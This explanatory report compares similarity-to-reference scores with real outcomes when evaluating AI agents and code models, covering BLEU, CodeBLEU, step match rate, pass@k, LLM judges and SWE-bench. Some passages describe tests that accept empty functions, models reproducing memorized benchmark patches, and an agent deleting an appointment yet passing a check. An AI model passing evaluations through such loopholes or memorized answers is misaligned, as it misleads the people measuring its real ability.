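# When similarity to a reference and real outcomes disagree in evaluating AI agents

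## What a similarity score measures and what counts as an outcome

Reference-based evaluation scores an AI system's output by how closely it resembles a stored answer, called the reference, which is usually made by a person. The reference may be a professional translation, a programmer's solution to an exercise, or a recording of the taps someone used to reserve a table on a phone. A program compares the output with the reference and returns a number, the similarity score. The outcome is what happens when the output is used, such as whether the code runs correctly, whether the restaurant has the reservation, or whether the translation's reader learns the right departure time.

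Developers care mainly about outcomes but often measure similarity instead. This works as long as the outputs that resemble the reference are also the ones that succeed. Researchers have tested whether this holds in programming, translation, summarization, web and phone use, and driving, and the answer varies with the task and the kind of agreement they look for. This question matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, because each action changes the situation the agent faces next, while a recorded reference stays the same.

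### Why evaluators use references

Scoring by similarity to a reference spread from machine translation. Committees of raters had long judged translations for intelligibility and fidelity. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) considered this too expensive for rapid development and close to impossible to repeat. Committees and test documents changed, and nobody could tell whether a 4 on one site's five-point scale meant the same as a 6 on another site's seven-point scale. Human reference translations have to be paid for only once. A computer can then score every new version of a system against them in seconds, and the same output always gets the same score. Summarization had the same problem with human evaluation. In *ROUGE*, Lin (2004) estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the field's main annual competition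 would take over 3,000 hours of human work.

Another reason to score agents against a recording is that a recording needs no running environment. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, includes a set of recorded tasks because real apps have accounts in different states, changing content, and login screens that get in the way. Code completion can also be hard to test by running the code. A completion tool may suggest half a line, and a program that lacks the other half may not parse even if the suggestion is perfect. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) gives this as a reason for still comparing text, and adds that a pass-or-fail check can give the same mark to a random string and to a suggestion with one wrong character.

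### BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU, the score that Papineni and colleagues proposed for translation, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the program works out the precision pₙ: the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It credits an n-gram no more often than the n-gram occurs in any single reference, so a system gains nothing by repeating a common phrase. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP), without which a system could score well by translating only the few words it was sure of:

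BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

In this formula, c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference, or of the reference closest in length if there are several. An output half as long as its reference keeps about 37% of its score. The program adds up matches and lengths over the whole test set before it divides, because BLEU was designed to compare systems over many sentences. It is imprecise on a single sentence, and a sentence that shares no four-word run with a reference scores zero unless the program applies a correction.

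In an invented example, the reference is "the flight leaves at nine tomorrow morning". The output "the flight leaves at nine tomorrow evening" is wrong by twelve hours, but its BLEU is 0.81 because it matches 6 of 7 words, 5 of 6 two-word runs, 4 of 5 three-word runs and 3 of 4 four-word runs. The output "the plane departs at nine tomorrow morning" means the same as the reference but scores only 0.43, because it matches 5 of 7, 3 of 6, 2 of 5 and 1 of 4.

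ROUGE is a family of scores for summaries. BLEU divides by the number of n-grams in the output, while ROUGE-N divides by the number in the references, which makes it a measure of recall:

ROUGE-N = n-grams of the references that also occur in the output ÷ all n-grams of the references

ROUGE-L instead uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this subsequence has L words, the reference has m words and the output has n words, then recall is R = L/m and precision is P = L/n. ROUGE-L combines them as (1 + β²)RP ÷ (R + β²P). Recall and precision count equally when β = 1. The summarization competition that Lin worked with set β so high that only recall counted.

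Lin gives an example with the reference "police killed the gunman". The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one of its three two-word sequences, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score, although the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L does better, with 0.75 for the faithful sentence and 0.50 for the reversed one. But it also gives 0.50 to "the gunman police killed", a clumsy phrase that contains all the right words. Both scores use word order only as a clue to meaning.

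### Edit similarity and one worked case

For code, the usual similarity score counts characters. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. *RepoCoder* (2023), a study of code completion, scales it by the length of the longer text:

Edit similarity = 1 − Levenshtein distance ÷ length of the longer text

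Suppose the task is to add two numbers, the reference is the 12-character line "return a + b", and answers are scored by edit similarity. The line "return a - b" has one wrong character, so it scores 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92. The line "return sum([a, b])" is correct and has 18 characters, but it is nine edits from the reference: five to insert "sum([", two to turn the space and the plus sign into a comma, and two to add the closing brackets. It scores 1 − 9/18 = 0.50, which is lower than the score for the line that subtracts.

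Whether this is a defect depends on what the score is meant to measure. *IntelliCode Compose* (2020), on a code-completion tool from Microsoft, used edit similarity because developers often accept an approximate suggestion and fix it afterwards. *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of programming benchmarks, likewise treats it as a measure of the effort a developer needs to correct a suggestion. By that standard, 0.92 is about right for the minus sign, provided the developer notices it. But 0.50 is wrong even as a measure of effort, because the line with "sum" needs no correction. The score measures the effort of turning a suggestion into the reference solution, which a developer has no reason to do if the suggestion already works.

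### Scores that compare meaning

Later scores try to measure more than matching words. BERTScore passes the output and the reference through a language model, which represents each word as a list of numbers (an embedding) that depends on its context. It then pairs words by how close their embeddings are, so "plane" can earn credit against "flight". *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues, 2022) describes COMET, a network that learns its score from human ratings in past translation competitions. It encodes the source sentence, the translation and the reference, then predicts the rating a human would give. Some learned scores drop the reference and compare the translation with its source. An evaluator can also ask a large language model for a grade. All of these methods can credit a good output that shares few words with the reference, but they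 are still estimates of how good a text looks, made without anyone using it.

Word-overlap scores are still useful when a correct answer can be written in only a few ways. *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) collected questions about Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian local knowledge and had native speakers judge language models' answers. Word-overlap scores did surprisingly well, which the paper attributes to the prevalence of named entities in the answers, such as singers' names, which can be written in few ways.

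### Step match rate

The reference for an agent is a trajectory, the sequence of situations a person met and actions they took in one attempt at the task. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines how an agent is compared with this reference. At each recorded step, the agent receives the task, the recorded screen and a history rebuilt from the recording. It proposes one action, which a program compares with the person's. The evaluation then moves to the next recorded screen, whether or not the agent's action would have led there.

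Step match rate = recorded steps at which the agent's action matches the person's ÷ all recorded steps

Papers also call this the step success rate, or exact match when the details of the action must agree as well as its type. In *MIND2WEB*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) recorded more than 2,000 tasks on 137 websites. They counted a step as successful if the agent chose both the right element of the page and the right operation on it, and a task as successful only if every step was successful. On new tasks from familiar websites, the model with the highest step success rate matched 52.0% of steps but matched every step in only 5.2% of tasks.

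Papers define a match differently. *Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier protocol that accepts a tap up to 14% of the screen away from the recorded point, and accepts typed text when its word overlap with the recorded text is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) requires the tap to land inside the recorded button and the text to match. *ElderBench* allows a tap to miss by up to 50 pixels. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide, 14% of the width is about 150 pixels, which is often enough to reach the neighbouring button. Step match rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even on the same recordings.

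### A ladder of outcomes

Outcomes also come in grades. The lowest is a passed test, where the evaluator runs the code on chosen inputs and checks the results. Next is the end state, where a program inspects the environment after the agent stops and checks whether the task is done, for example whether the calendar now holds the appointment. Fan and colleagues use such checks on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in 20 phone apps, alongside their recorded steps. Expert acceptance is higher still, as when the maintainer of a software project merges a change or a professional translator approves a text. The highest grade is the effect in actual use, such as whether the programmer finished sooner or the patient took the right dose. Not every task has every grade. Nobody can write unit tests for a translation, so research on translation mostly starts from expert ratings.

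Each measure can be a poor proxy for the next. A test that checks only for the new appointment will pass an agent that deleted an old one to make room, but the calendar's owner will not accept that result. Tests can also reject useful work. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked 49 professional programmers how useful short pieces of generated code would be as a starting point. The programmers rated 75 of the 77 pieces that passed their tests at least "somewhat useful", but they also rated 90 of the 213 that failed (42%) at least that useful, often because a small fix would repair the code. That share would probably differ in an ordinary sample, since the researchers deliberately included many problems on which tests and edit similarity disagreed. The study recorded opinions about usefulness and did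 not measure how long the programmers took to finish the work.

An expert's approval can be just as unreliable a guide to whether an output works in use. Moghe and colleagues describe a Chinese request for Jamaican food in Cambridge, which a translation system renders as "Does Cambridge have a good meal in Jamaica?" A rater might mark one serious error in an otherwise readable sentence, but a booking assistant that receives it searches for restaurants in Jamaica, so the request fails completely.

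Measures closer to the real outcome cost more and take longer, so evaluators tend to settle for less direct ones, for the same reasons they turned to references in the first place. When a similarity score and a test disagree, the test is usually better evidence, but it may also be a proxy for something nobody has measured.

### Offline and interactive evaluation

Offline evaluation means scoring an agent on recorded situations, so its actions do not change what it sees next. Interactive evaluation, which many papers call online evaluation, means letting the agent act in a live or simulated environment and scoring the result. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, did both with the same kind of agent, first on saved copies of web pages and then on the live websites, using a tool that turned the agent's decisions into browser actions. For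 the live runs, they left out every task that required a login and watched the agent to stop it from placing an order or changing somebody's profile.

Offline evaluation is safe and fast because it makes two assumptions, which Qu and colleagues state openly. It assumes that screens are static and the agent stays on the recorded path, and that a history of someone else's actions can replace the agent's own. They propose a halfway version, "semi-online" evaluation, which puts the agent's own action and reasoning into the history wherever they match the recording. The agent still sees only recorded screens, so this remains a form of offline evaluation.

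Some papers use "offline" more broadly than this report does, for any automatic measurement on a stored set of problems before a product reaches its users. Dibia and colleagues, for example, count unit tests among their "offline metrics", along with BLEU and edit similarity. But unit tests run the code and check what it does, so they belong on the ladder of outcomes. When a paper reports that "offline metrics" predict value, the term may therefore refer to similarity, tests, or both.

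### Three kinds of disagreement

A similarity score may be too high or too low as an estimate of how often an agent succeeds. *UItron* (2025), which presents an agent for phones and computers, reports that the agent consistently did better on live Chinese apps than on recordings. The paper attributes this to the agent's ability to recover from a mistake in a live app, whereas one mismatch on a recording fails the task. If two agents' scores are off by a similar amount, the error matters little to somebody who only wants to know which agent is better, but it does matter to somebody deciding whether an agent is good enough to release.

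A score may also rank systems wrongly. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which used automatic scores to rank entries in the main annual translation competition, warned that its ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use an automatic quality score to pick one. The later human evaluation was to replace this ranking. A score can also misrank two versions of one agent. *GUI-Libra* (2026) constructs a case in which the rate of matching the recorded action doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while the true chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

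A score may rank systems correctly and still fail to separate good individual outputs from bad ones, because its errors on individual outputs can cancel out when averaged over hundreds. Those errors still affect a developer who uses the score to filter outputs one at a time or to choose the best of several attempts.

Researchers usually express agreement as a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of numbers, x and y, follow a straight line:

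r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two measures. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks. Kendall's τ starts with the number of item pairs that the two measures order the same way, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides by the total number of pairs. None of the three shows whether scores are consistently too high or too low. For example, a score that is always half the success rate correlates perfectly with it.

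How well similarity scores agree with outcomes depends on whether the comparison is between systems or single outputs. System-level agreement compares each system's average score with its average outcome. Item-level agreement, which translation researchers call segment-level, compares the score and outcome of each output. In the invented table below, three systems attempt the same four tasks, and each cell gives the output's similarity score and whether the output worked.

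| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean similarity | Share that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25, works | 0.45, fails | 0.45, fails | 0.45, fails | 0.40 | 25% |
| B | 0.40, works | 0.40, works | 0.60, fails | 0.60, fails | 0.50 | 50% |
| C | 0.55, works | 0.55, works | 0.55, works | 0.75, fails | 0.60 | 75% |

Across the three systems, the correlation r between mean similarity and success rate is exactly 1, so a buyer who chose by mean similarity would get the best system. Across the twelve individual outputs, r is −0.41, and within every system the failures resemble the reference more than the successes do. A developer who kept only outputs with similarity above 0.5 would keep six, of which three fail, the same proportion as before filtering. The system-level correlation is also fragile, since adding a fourth system that has learned to imitate the references'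 wording, with a mean similarity of 0.70 and a success rate of 25%, lowers r to 0.13.

Real figures show a similar gap between system-level and segment-level correlations. In their first tests on Chinese, Papineni and colleagues compared BLEU with human judgments of three translation programs and two human translators. The correlation was 0.99 with judges who knew only English and 0.96 with bilingual ones. These are system-level correlations over only five points, and they would be high if the two humans simply scored well above the three programs. At the segment level, *DiffScore* (2026) reports an average Kendall correlation of 0.219 for BLEU on translations into English from seven languages, and 0.343 for BERTScore. The size of the drop means little, because Kendall's τ is usually lower than Pearson's r and the systems and texts were different. But a τ of 0.219 is weak, and readers could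 not have predicted it from the system-level correlation of 0.99.

The best score at the system level may also not be the best at the segment level. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of automatic scores on 16 language pairs. The system-level tests measured how well each score identified the better of two systems. The segment-level tests compared translations of the same source text, so that differences in difficulty between texts could not inflate a score's results. Large language models acting as judges did best at the system level. Three older scores that compare the translation with a reference did best at the segment level: YiSi-1 and BERTScore, which use embeddings, and chrF, which counts shared runs of characters. The organisers called the result surprising and could not yet fully explain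 it.

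## Generated functions: text overlap against unit tests

Short functions make it easy to compare similarity with outcomes, because an evaluator can check the same function against the text of a reference solution and also run it on test inputs. In *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) did both for TransCoder, a Facebook system that translates functions between C++, Java and Python. Most earlier code translation research had reported BLEU. The researchers collected 852 functions that GeeksforGeeks, a programming website, had published in all three languages, and counted a translation as correct if it returned the same output as the reference on every test input. The table gives the results for all six translation directions, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100.

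| Direction | Identical to the reference | BLEU | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C++ | 24.7% | 97.0 | 80.9% |
| C++ to Java | 3.1% | 85.4 | 60.9% |
| C++ to Python | 6.7% | 70.1 | 44.5% |
| Java to Python | 3.7% | 68.1 | 35.0% |
| Python to C++ | 4.9% | 65.4 | 32.2% |
| Python to Java | 0.8% | 64.6 | 24.7% |

Exact matching misses nearly all of the system's successes. About 95% of the working translations from C++ to Java differed from the reference in some way. BLEU overstates the system's success. The C++ to Java translations scored 85.4, but four in ten failed. In translations into Python, some failures came from small errors that hardly affect the overlap with the reference, such as writing "/" instead of "//" for whole-number division.

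In the table from Lachaux and colleagues, BLEU and the pass rate rank the six directions identically, and Pearson's r between them is 0.98. This does not support their statement that BLEU "does not correlate well" with the test results. BLEU does get the level wrong, and it also compresses the differences between directions. Java to Python beats Python to Java by 3.5 points of BLEU but by 10.3 points of pass rate. Exact matching, unlike BLEU, gets the order wrong, since it ranks C++ to Java fifth and that direction is second by pass rate.

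The agreement on ranking is weaker evidence for BLEU than it looks. The six rows describe one system on six tasks, so they offer little help to a developer choosing between two systems for the same translation direction. C++ and Java also have similar syntax, which probably both makes translation between them easier and raises the overlap. The researchers also picked functions that use a similar algorithm in each language, so a correct translation was likely to resemble the reference.

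### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

A programmer has more freedom when writing code from a description in words than when translating existing code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested how well Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote Python, could write functions from descriptions. They wrote 164 problems by hand and called the set HumanEval. Each problem has the first line of a function, a description of what the function should do, and an average of 7.7 unit tests.

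The researchers had the model attempt each problem many times, calculated the BLEU score of every attempt against the reference solution, and plotted the scores of passing and failing attempts separately for each problem. The two distributions overlapped heavily in the four randomly chosen problems the paper shows, so no BLEU cut-off would have separated working code from broken code. Failing attempts are certain to behave differently from the reference on at least one input, yet they often had higher BLEU scores than passing attempts. Because each comparison is within one problem, differences in length or difficulty between problems cannot explain the result.

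Chen and colleagues conclude that an improvement in BLEU may not mean more correct code. Their plots are good evidence of this when choosing among single outputs. They don't establish it for comparisons of whole models, because two distributions can overlap and still have different averages.

### How pass@k counts successes

The same paper made pass@k the usual way to report test results. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all the tests. An evaluator could generate k attempts per problem and count how many problems the model solves, but the answer would vary a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number of attempts, n (200 in their experiments), count the c attempts that pass, and calculate:

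pass@k = average over all problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. C(n, k) counts the possible sets of k attempts from the n, and C(n − c, k) counts the sets that contain only failures. Dividing the second count by the first gives the chance of drawing only failures.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and two pass. Of the C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs of attempts, C(3, 2) = 3 consist of two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c of n attempts pass, gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. It is too low on average because it allows the same failed attempt to be drawn twice. For example, a model that succeeds half the time has a true pass@2 of 0.75. If it makes only two attempts, the probabilities that zero, one or both pass are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.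 The first formula gives 0, 1 and 1 in these cases, which averages to 0.75. The simpler formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which averages to 0.625.

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt (pass@1) and 70.2% with 100 (pass@100), but the second figure assumes that somebody has tests to find the attempt that works. For a user without tests, pass@1 is more realistic. A version trained further on correct functions solved 77.5% of the problems within 100 attempts, and 44.5% when the researchers submitted only the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token.

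*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, calls pass@k the de facto standard for code generation. The metric is only as reliable as the tests it uses. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) checked the 230 Java problems in the CoderEval benchmark and found nine whose tests accepted an empty function.

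### CodeBLEU: adding syntax trees and data flow

Tests need a working environment and somebody to write them, so researchers also tried to improve the similarity scores. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, argued that BLEU ignores what distinguishes code from prose, such as its small set of keywords and its tree structure. Their score is a weighted average of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × keyword-weighted match + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match

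In the basic version each weight is 0.25. The keyword-weighted match compares single words, and a keyword such as "int" or "return" counts five times as much as any other word. The other two parts need some analysis of the code:

- For the syntax match, a program parses both texts into syntax trees, which represent how the parts of the code nest, for example a condition inside a loop. It removes the leaves, which hold the names of variables and functions, and calculates the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the output.
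- For the data-flow match, it builds a graph of where each variable gets its value from and replaces the variables' names with standard ones. The score is the share of the reference's links that also occur in the output.

To show why a metric should compare data flow, Ren and colleagues use a function that should calculate the mean of an array and return y. The generated version returns x instead. It scores 95 on BLEU and a perfect 100 on syntax match, but its data-flow graph differs from the reference's because the returned value comes from a different variable.

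CodeBLEU still measures resemblance to the reference. In another of the paper's examples, a Java function converts its result to the wrong type, uses a variable before declaring it and lacks a closing brace. The function would not compile, but its CodeBLEU is 69.73, the average of its four component scores (75.43, 74.91, 61.90 and 66.67). A correct function that differs from its reference only in the name of a variable scores less than 90.

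### From ratings of systems to tests of single outputs

Ren and colleagues validated CodeBLEU against human ratings alone, without running the code. Ten people who knew Java and C# rated outputs from 1 to 5 on three tasks: writing Java from a description, translating Java into C#, and fixing bugs in Java. CodeBLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.97, 0.94 and 0.92 for BLEU. These system-level correlations covered only four systems on each of the first two tasks and three on bug fixing. With so few points, almost any score that tends to rise with quality will correlate strongly. On bug fixing, the share of outputs identical to the reference, which the paper criticizes as too strict, had a correlation of 0.999.

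Small differences in similarity scores do not reliably show which model writes better code. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev and colleagues (2022) asked developers to rate two kinds of generated code: one-line Python answers to questions from the website Stack Overflow, and Python classes describing cards in the game Hearthstone. They had only five models for the first kind and two for the second, so they created artificial ones by replacing some of a model's outputs with better or worse ones. On the one-liners, a difference of less than five points on any of the six scores they studied, including BLEU and CodeBLEU, was too small to identify the better model with 95% certainty. On the card classes, which all follow nearly the same template, the threshold was two points. Papers had been declaring one model superior to another based on smaller differences than these. The character-based score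 chrF, which uses no knowledge of programming, suited the task better than CodeBLEU.

Correlations with test results are much lower for single outputs. CodeBERTScore is a version of BERTScore that uses a language model trained on code. Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, collected ten language models' answers to HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. CodeBERTScore's correlation with passing the tests was 0.16, slightly below the 0.19 of plain edit similarity. The two scores correlated strongly with each other (Kendall's τ = 0.72), which suggests that CodeBERTScore mostly measures how the code is written.

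*MATCH* (2025), which proposes a rival score, reports that CodeBLEU's correlation with functional correctness on HumanEval ranged from 0.16 to 0.49, depending on the programming language and the type of correlation. CodeBERTScore's correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.55, higher than in Naik's study.

Ren and colleagues got 0.97 by comparing scores with ratings for whole systems, whereas these figures come from comparing scores with test results for single outputs. The effects of these two changes can be separated because Naik's tables list each model's average scores and pass rate. Ranking the ten models by CodeBLEU agrees well with ranking them by tests, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.84 on HumanEval and 0.93 on MBPP. For CodeBERTScore, ρ is 0.90 on HumanEval. Most of the drop from 0.97 therefore seems to come from the move to single outputs. Either score would have been enough to tell strong models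 from weak ones on these problems.

The ranking is less reliable among models of similar quality. The ten models solved between 2% and 67% of HumanEval, and among the seven strongest, ρ for CodeBLEU falls to 0.54. There are also some large individual errors:

- One model, StarChat2, solved 37% of HumanEval and had a CodeBERTScore of 0.50, while a version of CodeLLaMA solved 2% and had 0.71.
- On MBPP, CodeBLEU placed CodeQwen1.5 above GPT-4, although GPT-4 solved 80% of the problems and CodeQwen1.5 solved 62%.

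### When wrong code looks like the reference

*Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) investigates why scores designed for code do so poorly. In one example, a function checks whether a text is a palindrome by comparing characters from both ends. Changing a single "!=" to "==" breaks it, but the two versions have a surface similarity of 0.99, measured as the average of edit similarity and syntax-tree similarity. A correct version that compares the text with its reverse has a surface similarity of 0.48 to the original.

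The researchers tested how much the scores depend on appearance using 1,000 pairs of programs, each a slow and a fast solution to the same problem. The programs in each pair do the same thing, so a score that measured function would not depend on how alike they looked. CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore correlated strongly with surface similarity (Spearman 0.87 and 0.88). CodeScore, a model trained on execution results to predict correctness, correlated much less strongly (0.35).

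In a further experiment, the researchers compared equivalent programs with two kinds of non-equivalent pairs. CodeBLEU appeared to recognize correct code when the non-equivalent pairs were solutions to different problems, averaging 0.17 on these and 0.49 on equivalent pairs. But it averaged 0.97 when each non-equivalent pair was a program and a slightly altered copy that gave different results on every test input. CodeScore, although trained on execution results, also scored the altered copies higher, at 0.98 compared with 0.59 for equivalent programs.

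These altered copies are a deliberately hard case. The experiment shows that the scores depend on wrong answers looking different from right ones, which is less likely when a model has nearly solved the problem. It cannot show how often the scores mislead in practice, because language models do not produce their mistakes by editing the reference. Further training may help. In an exploratory test, adding such pairs to CodeScore's training data cut its error on similar pairs by up to 85%.

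Dristi and Dwyer counted 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU for evaluation. Some researchers now give it a smaller role. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026), which addresses the same task as TransCoder, uses test results as its main measure and CodeBLEU only to describe how the translations are built.

### The case for keeping edit similarity

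Programmers want more from a suggestion than correctness. In the study by Dibia and colleagues, programmers found 42% of the failing outputs at least somewhat useful. One function failed its tests only because it did not take an absolute value. The participants' ratings of usefulness correlated more strongly with their estimates of the work needed to fix the code (r = 0.94) than with their judgments of whether it was correct (r = 0.87).

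Test results predicted usefulness better than text similarity did, with a correlation of 0.61, against 0.48 for edit similarity and 0.36 for BLEU. They also predicted estimated effort better than edit similarity did, at 0.62 against 0.48, although researchers had adopted edit similarity as a measure of that effort. The question about effort should have helped edit similarity, because it asked participants how much work it would take to turn the output into a correct solution similar to the human one, which they could see.

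Edit similarity was useful mainly for sorting the failures. Outputs that failed their tests and looked unlike the reference were usually of little value, while ratings of failures that resembled it varied widely. Dibia and colleagues therefore combined the two measures:

Combined score = min(1, test result + edit similarity)

The combined score gives any output that passes the tests a 1 and gives a failing output its edit similarity as partial credit. Its correlation with usefulness was 0.70, about 14% higher than that of tests alone. The formula has no adjustable weights to fit to the ratings, but the researchers designed it after examining those ratings and did not test it on new ones. The study's deliberately unusual mix of problems may also have affected the gain.

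Dibia and colleagues also defend using edit similarity on its own when running the code takes too many resources or is too risky. They expect correct solutions that look very different from the reference to be fairly uncommon, because programmers prefer conventional code and models learn from what programmers write. Before selecting their problems, they split their largest model's outputs at the median edit similarity. In 70% of cases, the output passed and was in the upper half or failed and was in the lower half, compared with 50% expected by chance. The association is real but too weak to use for accepting or rejecting individual functions.

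The argument for partial credit also assumes that a programmer will read the code and repair it. If a program runs the function without anyone looking at it, a nearly correct answer may be worth nothing, or may do more harm than an obvious failure.

### Judging code without running it

Another alternative to tests is to ask a language model whether the code is correct, which requires no reference either. Early results were poor. After removing problems with unreliable tests, Crupi and colleagues had eight models judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, then compared the verdicts with test results. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.21 on Java and 0.10 on Python, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It accepted 72% of the correct Java functions but also half of the wrong ones. On Python it was stricter, accepting 46% of the correct functions and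 35% of the wrong ones.

The instructions given to the judge can matter as much as the choice of model. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports that GPT-4o judged 52% of HumanEval cases correctly when asked directly, and 85% when told to compare the code's behaviour with the description. On MBPP, the same change raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only five points and lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's by four.

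Models that reason at length before answering do considerably better. In *CODE-DITING*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used extended test suites to label code from four small models, and checked some of the labels by hand. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave the right verdict on 92.5% of samples from HumanEval, 82.8% from MBPP and 74.8% from BigCodeBench, whose tasks call on many software libraries. Always giving the more common verdict would have been right 75%, 66% and 60% of the time. Yang and colleagues also report correlations of 0.81, 0.61 and 0.47, using a measure for yes-or-no verdicts that is equivalent to Pearson's r. Naik's 0.16 for CodeBERTScore came from other outputs, so the comparison is rough, but DeepSeek-R1's correlation is much higher even on BigCodeBench, the hardest of the three sets.

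These judges all date from early 2025 or before, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. More recently, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) studies whether a model's one-word verdict on its own code, and the internal activity behind that verdict, can predict correctness without extra reasoning. The study still runs tests to check the predictions.

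Appearance can mislead a model judge too. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of such judges in software engineering, cites an experiment in which adding redundant code changed their verdicts without changing the program's behavior. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that judges may score outputs that resemble what they would have written above outputs that do the task better. Such a judge is again scoring similarity to a reference, but the reference is its own unwritten style.

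## Repository patches: passing tests against being merged

Most programming work changes software that already exists. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, tests agents on this kind of work using past changes to 12 open-source Python projects. Each project keeps its code in a repository on GitHub, a website where users report bugs and request features as "issues". To resolve an issue, someone edits the code and submits the edits, called a patch, in a pull request. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge the patch into the main code.

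Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe how a past change becomes a task. The benchmark's builders collected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also added or changed tests. An agent receives the repository as it was before the merge, together with the text of the issue, and has to write a patch. It sees neither the human programmer's patch, which is the reference, nor the tests. These come in two sets:

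- Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human patch is in place. They check that the agent has resolved the issue.
- Pass-to-Pass tests pass both before and after the human patch. They check that the agent has not broken anything that used to work.

A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request touched, so a patch can break another part of the project and still succeed.

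In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 whose descriptions and tests seemed fair. This smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of progress in AI programming. Most of its tasks are small. The reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the project could finish about 90% of them within an hour, and the human patches for the tasks they rated quickest change five lines on average.

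### Tests written for one solution

SWE-bench grades a patch by running tests, not by comparing it with the text of the reference. But each task's tests came from the same pull request as the reference, so they can depend on choices that only its author made. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asked for type hints to appear in the diagrams that pylint draws. The reference added a function called get_annotation, a name the issue never mentions. The tests import that function by name, which in effect requires a patch to match one word of the reference exactly. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test in the file runs.

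Tests can also check more than the agent was asked to do. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three issues in one function of sympy, a mathematics library. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

To find out how common such faults are, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, as in the pylint case. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description did not mention, as in the sympy case.

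The faulty tasks make up about 16% of SWE-bench Verified even if all the unaudited ones are sound. Brand and Denain had estimated 5–10% eight months earlier, after inspecting 40 tasks that five leading agents had all failed. Both audits started from tasks that models failed, so they were likely to find overly strict tests. Neither set out to examine successes, which is where overly lenient tests would show up.

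A model can pass an overly strict test if it saw the reference during training. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to test what three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized from the benchmark. All three could reproduce the human patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had memorized more of the references. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

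### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

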